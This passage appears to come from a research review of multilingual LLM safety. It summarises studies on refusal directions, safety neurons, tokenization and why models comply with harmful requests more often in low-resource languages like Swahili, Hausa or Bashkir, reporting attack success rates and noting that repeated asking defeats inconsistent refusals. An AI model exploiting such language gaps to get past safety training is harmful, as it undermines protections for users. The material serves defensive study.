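For English and Arabic, the score was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters. At that rate, a model would need to see a fact about 110 times in Arabic to gain as much in English as it would from seeing it once in English. The score was only 5.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. Adding a loss that brought the activations of parallel passages closer together raised the smaller model's score to only 2.5%.

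To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. The second copy used different token numbers for the same pieces of text, so the copies acted as two languages with identical grammar and meanings but no tokens in common. Transfer was about zero, even when both copies contained the same documents. The transfer score rose to 82.7% when matching tokens shared half of their embeddings, the numbers a model first uses to represent each token.

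These results suggest that parallel text could matter more for languages in different scripts than for those tested by Leino and Tiedemann and by Shao and colleagues. The languages in those two studies all use the Latin alphabet and share many names and word fragments, which may help a model connect them without translations. Qorib and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Briakou and colleagues in which models lost the ability to translate between English and languages in non-Latin scripts when the researchers removed bilingual text.

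Other experiments found that facts transfer poorly or unevenly between languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text with every mention of the people and things in the test removed. Only a small fraction of the English facts carried over, and facts related to Persian culture transferred least. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), which used small models and artificial languages, one model learned both years and cities perfectly within each language. It could then give the years perfectly in the other language, but not the cities.

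Refusals may transfer between languages more easily than facts, as they did with Bu and colleagues' consistency loss. This may be because a model needs only a rough understanding of a request to refuse it.

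## Measurements inside the model: whether languages share the features behind refusal

Refusals may transfer between languages because a model converts text in many languages into partly shared features in its middle layers. If refusal depends on those features, safety training in English should work for any Swahili prompt that activates them and fail for one that doesn't. Researchers test this by comparing a model's activations across languages, or by changing part of the model and checking whether its refusals change. The second test is better evidence of cause, because activations can be similar across languages without affecting what the model does.

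### Layers, activations and directions

A model represents each token in the prompt as a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096 numbers per token and updates them in 32 steps, called layers.

It helps to picture each list as a point in space and a direction as an arrow between points. To find a direction related to refusal, researchers average the activations for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

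$$
r = \bar{x}_{harmful} - \bar{x}_{harmless}
$$

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal in English. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model more likely to refuse.

Each language has its own arrow, and researchers compare two arrows by their directions and by how far one extends along the other. Suppose the activations had only two numbers, the English arrow were (2, 0) and the Hausa arrow were (0.5, 1.5). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular arrows, would be 0.32. The Hausa arrow would extend 0.5 units along the English arrow, which is 2 units long, so it would retain 25% of the English signal.

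### Where languages overlap most

Languages seem to overlap most in the middle layers. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests in several languages and grouped the activations at each layer, once by language and once by request. They rated each grouping with a silhouette score, which is high when points lie close to their own group and far from the others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations grouped mainly by language in the early and late layers, and mainly by request in the middle.

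Neurons, the individual units within a layer, show a similar pattern in mathematics. Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, recorded how often each neuron was active as a model solved problems in ten languages. Neurons active in all ten languages dominated the middle layers, while those tied to one language, or to several but not all, were most common in the early layers and in the last layers, where the model prepares its output.

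The researchers then trained the model with MAPO, which rewards solutions that agree with the English one. Training increased the activity of each type of neuron in the layers where that type matters. MAPO therefore seems to strengthen both the language-specific and the shared steps, rather than just making every language look the same inside the model. The experiment covered only arithmetic, so it can't show whether refusals use the shared neurons.

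### A refusal direction that works in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the refusal direction in 14 languages. They machine-translated English prompts into the other 13 and kept only the harmful ones that the model tended to refuse in each language. The resulting directions were nearly parallel across languages.

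They then added the English direction to the activations while models answered 572 harmful prompts per language. In Gemma 2 9B, the compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse) fell to 0% in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where it fell only from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one, and tests that weakened the direction also suggested that languages share it.

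If languages share the refusal direction, something else must explain why models refuse less often in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score for that separation was 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai. The activations of harmful prompts that the model answered lay between the two groups, and moving them towards those of refused prompts made the model refuse nearly all of these prompts.

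However, the separation scores don't fit the safety results well. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues think the Yoruba score is high because the harmful prompts form a compact group, even though that group is not well separated from the harmless prompts.

### Four African languages with little of the English signal

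Oppong, Sahil and colleagues reported results in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) that seem to contradict the idea of a universal refusal direction. They machine-translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote localised versions. The table shows how much of the English signal the translated prompts retained at layer 16 of three models. A negative number means that harmful prompts moved the activations away from the English refusal direction.

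| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Localised prompts gave similar results, and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with those of the translated prompts. Most of the signal therefore disappears when the language changes, whether or not the prompt refers to local culture.

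A weak signal doesn't always mean that the model failed to understand the prompt. In one example, Mistral wrote a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request. Oppong and colleagues conclude that models can understand a request without connecting it to what they learned about refusing in English.

It is unclear how well this measure predicts refusals. The researchers also estimated how likely the models were to begin an answer with a standard refusal phrase. For translated prompts, this likelihood averaged 3.57% in Hausa and 0.22% in Swahili, even though Hausa retained almost none of the English signal in any model and Swahili retained the most in Llama. The estimate misses refusals worded differently, which may explain part of the mismatch.

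Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational because they measured activations without changing them. They also warn that models split Amharic text into many small fragments, which may distort the activations before any processing related to refusal begins.

### How both findings can be true

Both studies used models from the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, but English is the only language that both studies covered. The English direction worked least well in Yoruba, the only African language in the earlier study.

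The two studies also tested different parts of the process. Wang and colleagues showed what happens when the refusal direction is active, while Oppong and colleagues measured whether harmful prompts activate it. The direction can cause refusal in every language even if harmful prompts in some languages don't activate it.

The choice of prompts probably widened the disagreement. Wang and colleagues kept prompts that the model tended to refuse, so the direction was likely to be active. Oppong and colleagues did not filter their prompts this way. If a model rarely refuses in Hausa, the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless Hausa prompts may reflect their subject matter more than refusal.

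A replication from October 2026 supports this explanation. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added the English direction to Qwen2.5 14B for prompts in three more languages:

| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
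| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian and roughly halved it in Bashkir and Tajik, much as it had in Yoruba. Yet at layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. A language can therefore respond to the English direction even when its own direction has almost no similarity to it, so the low similarities for Hausa and Twi don't rule out the same response there.

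Ivanova also found that the similarity with English peaked around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from a single layer, so they could have missed a signal that is stronger in other layers.

Languages thus share these features to varying degrees. The Belarusian direction worked well in other languages, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. These results come from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova checked through Russian, Turkish and Farsi. Adding the English direction to Hausa and Twi prompts, in the models that Oppong and colleagues used, would test more directly whether the two findings are compatible.

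This technique isn't a finished defence. It pushes the model towards refusal whatever the user asks, so it could also increase over-refusal.

### Training only the parts linked to safety

If harmful prompts in some languages don't activate the features behind refusal, training might strengthen the connection between the two. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, tried this by training only a small set of neurons. They ran each model on 802 harmful requests with refusals and on 1,000 ordinary exchanges, and estimated how much the output depended on each neuron. In each layer, they kept the 3% of neurons that mattered most for the harmful requests, except those also in the top 3% for the ordinary exchanges.

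The neurons that remain for both English and another language, such as Bengali, are the shared safety neurons. Languages with more of them tended to have a lower ASR. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the English safety neurons on the 802 requests and refusals, in English and in translation. They wanted requests in other languages to activate more of these neurons, and the number of shared neurons rose in Llama 3.1 8B.

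In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pathways, which are links between safety neurons in neighbouring layers. They linked two neurons if the neurons tended to be active together more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, or if changing the first had an unusually large effect on the second. They then trained only the English pathways, again using English and translated refusals.

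Both teams also trained an equal number of randomly chosen parts as a control. The table shows the average ASR on MultiJail.

| Model | Neuron study: before | Random neurons | Safety neurons | Pathway study: before | Random pathways | Safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.93% | 5.12% | 1.59% | 10.93% | 9.61% | 2.54% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.86% | 19.46% | 8.75% | 28.11% | 26.94% | 8.29% |
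| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.47% | 13.06% | 2.22% | 31.91% | 8.96% | 4.97% |

Training the chosen parts always worked better than training random ones. In Llama, though, training random neurons still gave 63% of the improvement, and training random pathways gave 85%, so much of the benefit there must have come from the translated refusals themselves, regardless of which parts were trained. In Qwen3, random training barely helped, so nearly all the improvement depended on which neurons were trained.

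The Qwen3 result for pathways looks fragile. Training only the neurons that were active together left the ASR at 23.5%. Adding the other kind of link enlarged the trained set by about 6% and lowered the ASR to 8.3%, but training all the safety neurons, including those on the pathways, gave 23.7%. It is unclear why such a small change in the set would matter so much, and repeated runs would show whether it does. Qwen3 also refused more harmless prompts after pathway training (5.6%, up from 1.6%), while the other two models refused fewer.

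The studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. Gemma's starting ASR is also identical in both, even though they average over different sets of languages. In the neuron study, Gemma and Llama have identical results for LoRA, a common method that trains a small number of added parameters, so at least one set is probably wrong. In the pathway study, LoRA matched pathway training in Gemma and came close in Llama (5.94% against 4.97%), but did much worse in Qwen3 (24.90% against 8.29%).

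Zhang and colleagues searched only the model's attention parts, which combine information from different tokens, while Miao and colleagues searched only the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately. Both found neurons that were useful to train, so safety probably doesn't depend on one small group of neurons in a single part of the model.

#### Why English examples may not be enough

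The same two studies disagree about training on English refusals alone. In Gemma, English-only training of safety neurons raised the average ASR on MultiJail from 10.9% to 23.5%, while English-only training of pathways lowered it from 12.3% to 3.9%. Miao and colleagues offer an approximation that shows how either result could occur. For one small training step, the change in the loss for a target language is

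$$
\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\left(g_t \cdot g_{en} + \alpha \lVert g_t \rVert^2\right)
$$

where η is the size of the step and α is the weight given to translated examples. The gradients g_t and g_en describe how changes to the shared pathways would affect the loss in the target language and in English. If they point the same way, their product is positive and English training makes the model safer in the target language. If they point in opposite directions, English training makes it less safe.

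The second term can't be negative, so translated examples help even when English ones don't. With English examples alone, α is zero and the result depends entirely on whether the gradients agree. Two languages can therefore share many neurons without safety transferring between them. The approximation holds only for small steps, and it assumes that changes outside a language's own pathways hardly affect its safety.

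Safety transferred to languages that the researchers left out of the training data. When Zhang and colleagues excluded Bengali, Llama's Bengali ASR still fell from 66% to 13% on one test and from 73% to 15% on another. Miao and colleagues excluded each of five languages in turn, and Gemma's average ASR in the excluded language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In both experiments, the training data still included several languages besides English.

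Training so few parameters also seems to preserve general ability. Gemma's average score on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, was 54.7% before Zhang and colleagues trained its safety neurons and 55.5% afterwards. Training all its parameters cut the score to 23.9%. But that version also scored 12.9% on a four-option knowledge test, where guessing would score about 25%, so something probably went wrong in the run.

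### Training at the layer organised by meaning

Yang and colleagues designed LASA to use what they call the semantic bottleneck, the layer where grouping by request exceeds grouping by language by the widest margin. They train a small classifier on the activations at that layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests. They then train the model to answer using the classifier's output as well as the prompt. The loss is a version of KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of preference pairs.

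Every trained model used training data in English, Chinese and Korean only, so tests in Swahili and Bengali show whether safety can transfer without examples in those languages. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: Swahili | Llama 3.1 8B: Bengali | Qwen2.5 7B: Swahili | Qwen2.5 7B: Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46% | 39% | 56% | 27% |
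| DPO | 19% | 15% | 47% | 15% |
| KTO | 19% | 9% | 57% | 11% |
| MPO | 28% | 14% | 46% | 16% |
| LASA | 8% | 5% | 13% | 5% |

KTO is the fairest comparison because LASA uses a similar loss. The largest difference is for Qwen2.5 in Swahili, where KTO did not lower the attack success rate and LASA cut it by more than three-quarters. Judging from the results, the test used about 100 prompts per language, so the smaller differences could be chance. On a translated version of HarmBench, LASA also did much better than KTO for Qwen2.5 in Swahili (25% against 73%), but slightly worse for Llama in Bengali (17% against 15%).

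These results are good evidence that the middle layers contain information about harm that ordinary safety training leaves unused in some languages. They don't separate the effect of the choice of layer from the effect of adding a classifier, but comparing LASA with an otherwise identical version that uses a late layer would.

LASA still depends on how well the model understands the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the classifier recognised harmful Swahili requests more accurately as the model's Swahili knowledge score rose, until the gains levelled off. LASA may therefore help little in a language the model barely understands.

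### Changing a model without retraining it

Two other methods transfer safety by altering a finished model's weights directly. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) start with a model trained for safety in English and another fine-tuned for a low-resource language. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that the method uses activations to find the layers most important for safety in the English model, then moves them into the low-resource language model. It can also blend corresponding parts of the two models, depending on how specialised each part is.

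Shin and Hwang report fewer harmful answers on MultiJail, and scores on knowledge, reading and mathematics similar to those of the original low-resource model. Both models presumably must share the same base model, or their layers would not fit together.

Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, change only the weights of safety neurons. They first amplified the English safety neurons, which reduced harmful answers in several languages by very different amounts. To understand why, they compared the sets of safety neurons in each pair of languages, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was highest between high-resource languages and lower in pairs that included a low-resource language. If a Bengali request mostly activates other neurons, amplifying the English ones can't reduce harmful answers much.

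The editing method therefore changes the weights so that harmful requests in a low-resource language produce activations closer to those for the English versions. It looks for the change ΔW that minimises

$$
\lVert X_{low}\,\Delta W - D\rVert^2 + \gamma\lVert X_{safe}\,\Delta W\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2
$$

X_low holds the inputs to the safety neurons for harmful requests in the low-resource language, and X_safe holds the inputs for harmless requests. D is the gap between the neurons' current outputs and the English ones. The second term limits changes to how the model handles harmless requests, and the third keeps the edit small. Liang and colleagues also restrict the edit to a few independent patterns of change to avoid overfitting a small sample.

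For example, a neuron might have a single input and a weight of 0.5. A harmful Bengali request gives an input of 2 and an output of 1, while the English version gives an output of 3. Raising the weight by 1 would close the gap, but if a harmless request has an input of 1, γ is 1 and λ is negligible, the best increase is 0.8. The output for the harmful Bengali request then rises to 2.6, but the output for the harmless one also rises from 0.5 to 1.3. A real neuron has thousands of inputs, so the edit can rely on those that are active mainly for harmful requests.

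Solving this problem takes one calculation rather than repeated training steps. Liang and colleagues report that the edit substantially lowered the ASR in low-resource languages for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with little effect on general reasoning. The formula is approximate because it ignores the non-linear step that turns a neuron's weighted inputs into its output. The method still needs parallel data because it takes its target from the English version of each harmful request.

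## Statistical and diagnostic studies of the causes

Changing one set of neurons or one part of the training data can show that it matters, but not how much of the gap between languages it explains in ordinary models. Some researchers estimate that share from the scores of many models in many languages. Others divide a task into steps and look for the step where a model fails.

### Dividing up the differences in scores

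In *DEPART*, Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026) collected scores for seven open models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, on nine tests of understanding and knowledge and six of reasoning, across 63 languages. The same languages tended to be hard for all the models. The median agreement in language rankings was about 0.75, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could reflect errors in the tests, because a badly translated question can lower every model's score in that language.

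The researchers then used variance decomposition, which divides the spread in a set of scores among its possible sources. Suppose the average score is 65%, one test is 5 points easier than average, one model is 2 points better than average, and Bengali is 8 points harder. The expected score for that model on that test in Bengali is 64%. If the real score is 60%, the missing 4 points may come from a particular combination, such as a model that is unusually weak in Bengali, or from chance. Repeating this for every score shows how much of the total spread comes from each source:

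| Source of the spread | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Combination of test and model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Differences in how tokenization affects each model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Combination of model and language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Combination of test and language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language, beyond its measured features | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Unexplained | 6.3% | 13.8% |

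On understanding tests, some models were better overall. The largest model, from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, averaged 74.1%, while Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, averaged 35.4%. On reasoning tests, a model could do well in mathematics and badly in common sense, so a single average for "multilingual reasoning" is a poor measure of either.

These percentages are shares of all the variation in scores, so the two-thirds attributed to the choice of model is not a share of the gap between languages. The 1.5% attributed to language is what remained after the calculation accounted for features such as script, so it does not mean that language hardly matters.

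Uppadhyay and colleagues first measured the gap between languages with a statistical model that left out language features. A typical language was 7.8 points from the average in understanding and 8.8 points in reasoning. They then added each language's script, family and resources, and its distance from English in grammar, sounds and geography. The typical gap fell to 3.5 points in understanding and 2.1 in reasoning. Variance uses squared distances, so these falls mean that the features explained 79% of the variance between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning.

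Those percentages may be too high. The paper lists about 18 scripts and 19 language families for 63 languages, so some scripts and families probably have only one language in the sample. In those cases, the script or family label does little more than identify the language. The paper leaves a third group of tests, on writing, out of its main results because nine of the ten scripts in that group appeared only once.

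#### Which features matter most

Training data, script and distance from English are correlated, so the study can't separate how much each contributes to the gap. Languages of one family often share a script, for example, and languages close to English tend to have more text. The study instead estimates how many points a score changes when one of these features rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The table gives these estimates with their 90% intervals.

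| Feature | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the model's activations to those for English | +6.5 (5.1 to 7.9) | +9.4 (7.4 to 11.6) |
| Resources available in the language | +2.2 (−0.5 to 5.0) | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.0) |
| Tokens per word | −2.1 (−5.0 to 0.5) | −5.1 (−11.2 to 0.7) |
| Distance from English in grammar | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.0) | +2.5 (−1.5 to 7.0) |
| Distance from English in sounds | +0.9 (−0.4 to 2.0) | +0.7 (−1.2 to 3.0) |
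| Geographic distance from English | −1.1 (−4.1 to 2.0) | −0.7 (−4.4 to 3.0) |

Representation alignment with English has the clearest link to accuracy, but it is correlated with the amount of training data. When the researchers left alignment out of the analysis, the estimates for resources rose to 3.8 and 5.7 points. A model that has learned from more text in a language probably represents it more like English and also answers better in it, so increasing the similarity alone might improve accuracy much less than the table suggests. Zhao and colleagues tested two methods that increase the similarity, and found that one barely changed the rate of harmful answers and the other raised it.

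The study rates each language's resources on a published scale from 1 to 5, a rough proxy for training data. Average understanding scores rose from 43.2% in the lowest-rated group to 68.0% in the highest, and average reasoning scores rose from 38.2% to 71.4%.

### When the same sentence takes more tokens

Before a model reads a text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary by merging pieces that often occur together in a sample of text. The sample is usually mostly English, so a common English word becomes one token. The Odia word for "house", ଘର, has two characters, which a computer stores as six bytes. A tokenizer with no merged pieces for Odia would need six tokens for this word.

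*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, November 2026) compared nine tokenizers on 2,009 sentences translated into languages of India. With the tokenizer that OpenAI uses for GPT-4o and GPT-5, an English sentence averaged 26 tokens. The same content took 1.57 times as many in Hindi, 5.01 times as many in Odia and 13.7 times as many in Santali. The table shows the effect on how much text fits in a context window (the amount a model can process at once) of 128,000 tokens, and on the cost of a customer-support chatbot.

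| Language | Tokens per sentence | Sentences that fit in the window | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 4,900 | $600 |
| Hindi | 41 | 3,100 | $944 |
| Odia | 131 | 980 | $3,004 |
| Santali | 358 | 360 | $8,200 |

The costs are based on the researchers' example of 100,000 GPT-4o chats, each with 800 input tokens and 400 output tokens in English, and on the assumption that the chatbot replies in the user's language. Fixed English instructions at the start of each chat would narrow the difference in cost.

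A better tokenizer can remove most of the extra tokens that these languages need compared with English. GPT-4's older tokenizer needed 4.78 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, while the one in Sarvam-105B needs only 1.43 times as many for Odia. Using the Latin alphabet helps but isn't enough, since Mizo uses it and still took about twice as many tokens as English with every tokenizer. Outside India, *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a ratio of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

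#### Effects on learning

The same number of training tokens holds less content in a language that needs more tokens per sentence. With the GPT-4o tokenizer, a billion tokens would hold about 38 million English sentences of average length but fewer than 8 million Odia ones. Token counts can therefore overstate how much content the training data contains in a low-resource language.

Training on the same content takes more tokens in a language that uses more tokens per word. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that training costs grow with the square of tokens per word, so doubling the tokens would raise the cost of a model like Llama 3.1 405B from $105 million to $420 million. That seems too high for a model of fixed size. By the usual approximation, computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so the cost would only double.

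Splitting words into small pieces may also make it harder for a model to connect languages. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, facts hardly transferred between two copies of English that shared no tokens, even though the copies had identical grammar and meanings.

The effect of tokens per word on accuracy is less certain than its effect on cost. In DEPART, the average effect on accuracy was unclear, but the effect varied by about six points between models on reasoning tests. An efficient tokenizer doesn't guarantee good answers. Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B use the same tokenizer, but the smaller model averaged 35.4% in understanding and the larger one 59.1%.

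### How languages compete within one model

A model stores what it learns about every language in the same parameters. If developers add languages without enlarging the model, each language may get less capacity, and predictions can get worse in all of them. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Sharing parameters also reduces this effect, because much of what a model learns from Spanish applies to Portuguese.

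Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured both effects in 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the formula

$$
L = c + \frac{a\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{K^{0.04}\,D^{\beta}}
$$

L is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens per language. The other letters are constants. Adding languages increases the first fraction, and therefore the loss, unless the model grows. It slightly decreases the second fraction, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns from others.

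According to this formula, a developer who wants four times as many languages without losing quality needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Suppose a model with 2 billion parameters learns 10 languages from 100 billion tokens each. For 40 languages, it would need 2.8 billion parameters and 2.74 trillion tokens, or 68.5 billion per language, which is 32% less than before. The total computation would grow by a factor of about 3.8.

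Many languages don't have that much text. The MrBERT corpus has 5 billion tokens of Latvian, so the developer would have to repeat it almost 14 times. Longpre and colleagues found diminishing returns from heavy repetition in Hindi and Swahili. For a language like Latvian, a shortage of text may therefore matter more than competition for parameters.

The benefit of sharing also depends on which languages a model learns together. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and gave each pair a transfer score, where zero means the second language neither helped nor hurt the first. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, which supports using it as the source of transfer. Help in one direction did not predict help in the other, and Urdu and Pashto transferred badly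 with every other language.

*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) argues mathematically that languages needn't compete severely for a model's capacity. It proves that the capacity needed to represent languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 would take no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows what an ideal model could do. In practice, the paper still found a decline as languages were added, and the size of the decline depended on the data, the amount of computation and the method of evaluation.

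Neither paper measured refusals. A model that predicts Swahili text slightly less accurately could be just as safe, or much less safe if it no longer detects harmful requests.

### The step at which a model goes wrong

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes it easier to see where they fail. When a question is in Swahili, many restate it in English, reason in English and then answer in Swahili. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested which of these steps causes the gap between languages.

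One study removed failures of understanding by inserting a correct English version of the question at the start of the model's reasoning. It removed failures in writing the answer by taking the answer directly from the reasoning, and it attributed any remaining gap to the reasoning itself.

On easy mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B scored 96.5% in English and 29.3% in Swahili, a gap of 67.2 points. Its Swahili score rose to 31.7% when the researchers took the answer from the model's reasoning, to 88.0% when they supplied the question in English, and to 90.1% when they did both. Supplying the English question therefore added 58.7 points alone and 58.4 points when combined with the other change. The average, 58.6 points, is an estimate of the part of the gap due to understanding. The same calculation gives 2.3 points for writing the answer, which leaves 6.4 for reasoning.

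Larger models had smaller gaps, but understanding remained the largest cause. The last column applies the researchers' calculation to Swahili.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with the English question | Share of gap from understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.1% | 7.2% | 67.7% | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.3% | 61.3% | 93.3% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 95.2% | 73.3% | 92.0% | 87% |
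| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0% | 78.7% | 88.8% | 55% |

These models are all small by current standards. After correcting a test of similar problems, Peter and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored only 1.2 points lower in Swahili than in English, so there may be little gap left to explain for the strongest models at this level of difficulty.

The method may overstate the role of understanding, because some of the test questions come from MGSM, which contains mistranslations, and supplying the original English also corrects those. The effect is probably small in Swahili, where Peter and colleagues' corrections removed only 3.6 points of gpt-oss-20b's 22-point shortfall.

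#### Translating only the questions a model misunderstands

If misunderstanding causes most of the gap, a developer could translate only the questions the model misunderstands. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect misunderstanding from the model's activations at the end of its reasoning. When the classifier detected a misunderstanding, GPT-4.1 translated the question into English and the model tried again with the translation.

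For Qwen3 4B, the method raised average accuracy on the easy mathematics problems from 81.1% to 88.0% by translating 19.3% of the questions. It translated 86.4% of the Swahili questions but only 3.7% of the Spanish ones. Translating every question raised accuracy to 89.4%, so the method achieved 83% of the gain from full translation. On science and engineering questions, it translated about the same share but achieved only 42% of the gain from full translation, with accuracy rising from 72.7% to 74.3% rather than 76.5%.

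The first attempt adds delay, though a classifier that saw only the first 4,096 tokens of reasoning worked about as well. Translating into a language other than English worked less well, especially when the language was Telugu.

### Knowing an answer without expressing it

Mathematics problems with numerical answers barely test how well a model writes. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (Bafna, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on a task where the output matters more, translating single words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages.

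One study used the logit lens, which shows what word a model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. Often the correct meaning appeared at an earlier layer in another language, most commonly English, but the final answer was wrong. A model might reach "cat" and then fail to produce the Marathi word. Such failures accounted for more than half of all errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya 23 and 78% for Llama 3.1.

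These shares may be too high, because the check on earlier layers accepted the correct word in any language except the source, while the final answer had to be in the target language. When the source was a low-resource language, the main problem was more often understanding. Aya 23 often failed to understand Telugu words even when translating them into French.

The two studies are compatible, since a model can fail to answer safely either because it misinterprets the request or because it can't write the answer. After self-distillation, Qwen3 8B rarely gave harmful answers in Swahili, but 57.1% of its answers to harmful requests were invalid. A better translation of the request would not help a model that identifies it as harmful but can't write a refusal.

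#### Uncertainty about facts

A model can also recall a fact reliably in one language but not in another. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models on facts from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language. One question, from a Hindi page, was when the organisation Kreeda Bharti began. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right year, 1992, in Hindi but was often wrong in Hebrew.

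If the model had no access to the fact in Hebrew, its guesses should be unrelated to the Hindi answer. If it was only less certain, its guesses should vary around the right year. To distinguish these cases, the researchers collected ten answers to each question in each language and combined them. The gap between languages shrank as they combined more answers. They estimate that greater uncertainty, rather than a different underlying answer, explains the gap for about 90% of the Wikipedia questions and 95% of the questions on a multiple-choice test. Methods that combine answers improved transfer between languages by up to 12 points.

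Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer of invented facts between English and Arabic. They used much smaller models than Piratla and colleagues did, and controlled which facts appeared in each language. Some of the knowledge in Piratla and colleagues' test may not have needed to transfer, because a fact with a Wikipedia page in only one language may still appear in other languages elsewhere on the web.

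A model's uncertainty is more dangerous in refusals than in factual answers. If a model refuses a harmful request six times out of ten, a majority vote over its responses would result in a refusal, but someone who asks repeatedly will soon get an answer.

#### Grammar in 101 languages

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tests whether models have knowledge of grammar that they don't express when asked. The test has about 121,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". It measures whether a model gives the correct sentence a higher probability, and separately whether the model picks that sentence when asked which is correct. A model that does better on the first measure has some knowledge that it doesn't express.

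In the seven languages with the most text, this difference was 22.8 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 3.8 points for the largest (27 billion). In the 36 languages with the least text, it was 3.5 points for the smallest and 4.7 for the largest. Even the largest model had little knowledge to express in these 36 languages, so the small difference does not indicate success. It assigned the correct sentence a higher probability only 61.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

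Chen and Jumelet also found that fine-tuning and preference alignment made models worse at grammar. The table shows how often models gave the correct sentence the higher probability, averaged over the largest model in each of six families. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy above chance, calculated from these averages.

| Text available in the language | Before later training | After | Points lost | Share lost |
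|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| High | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

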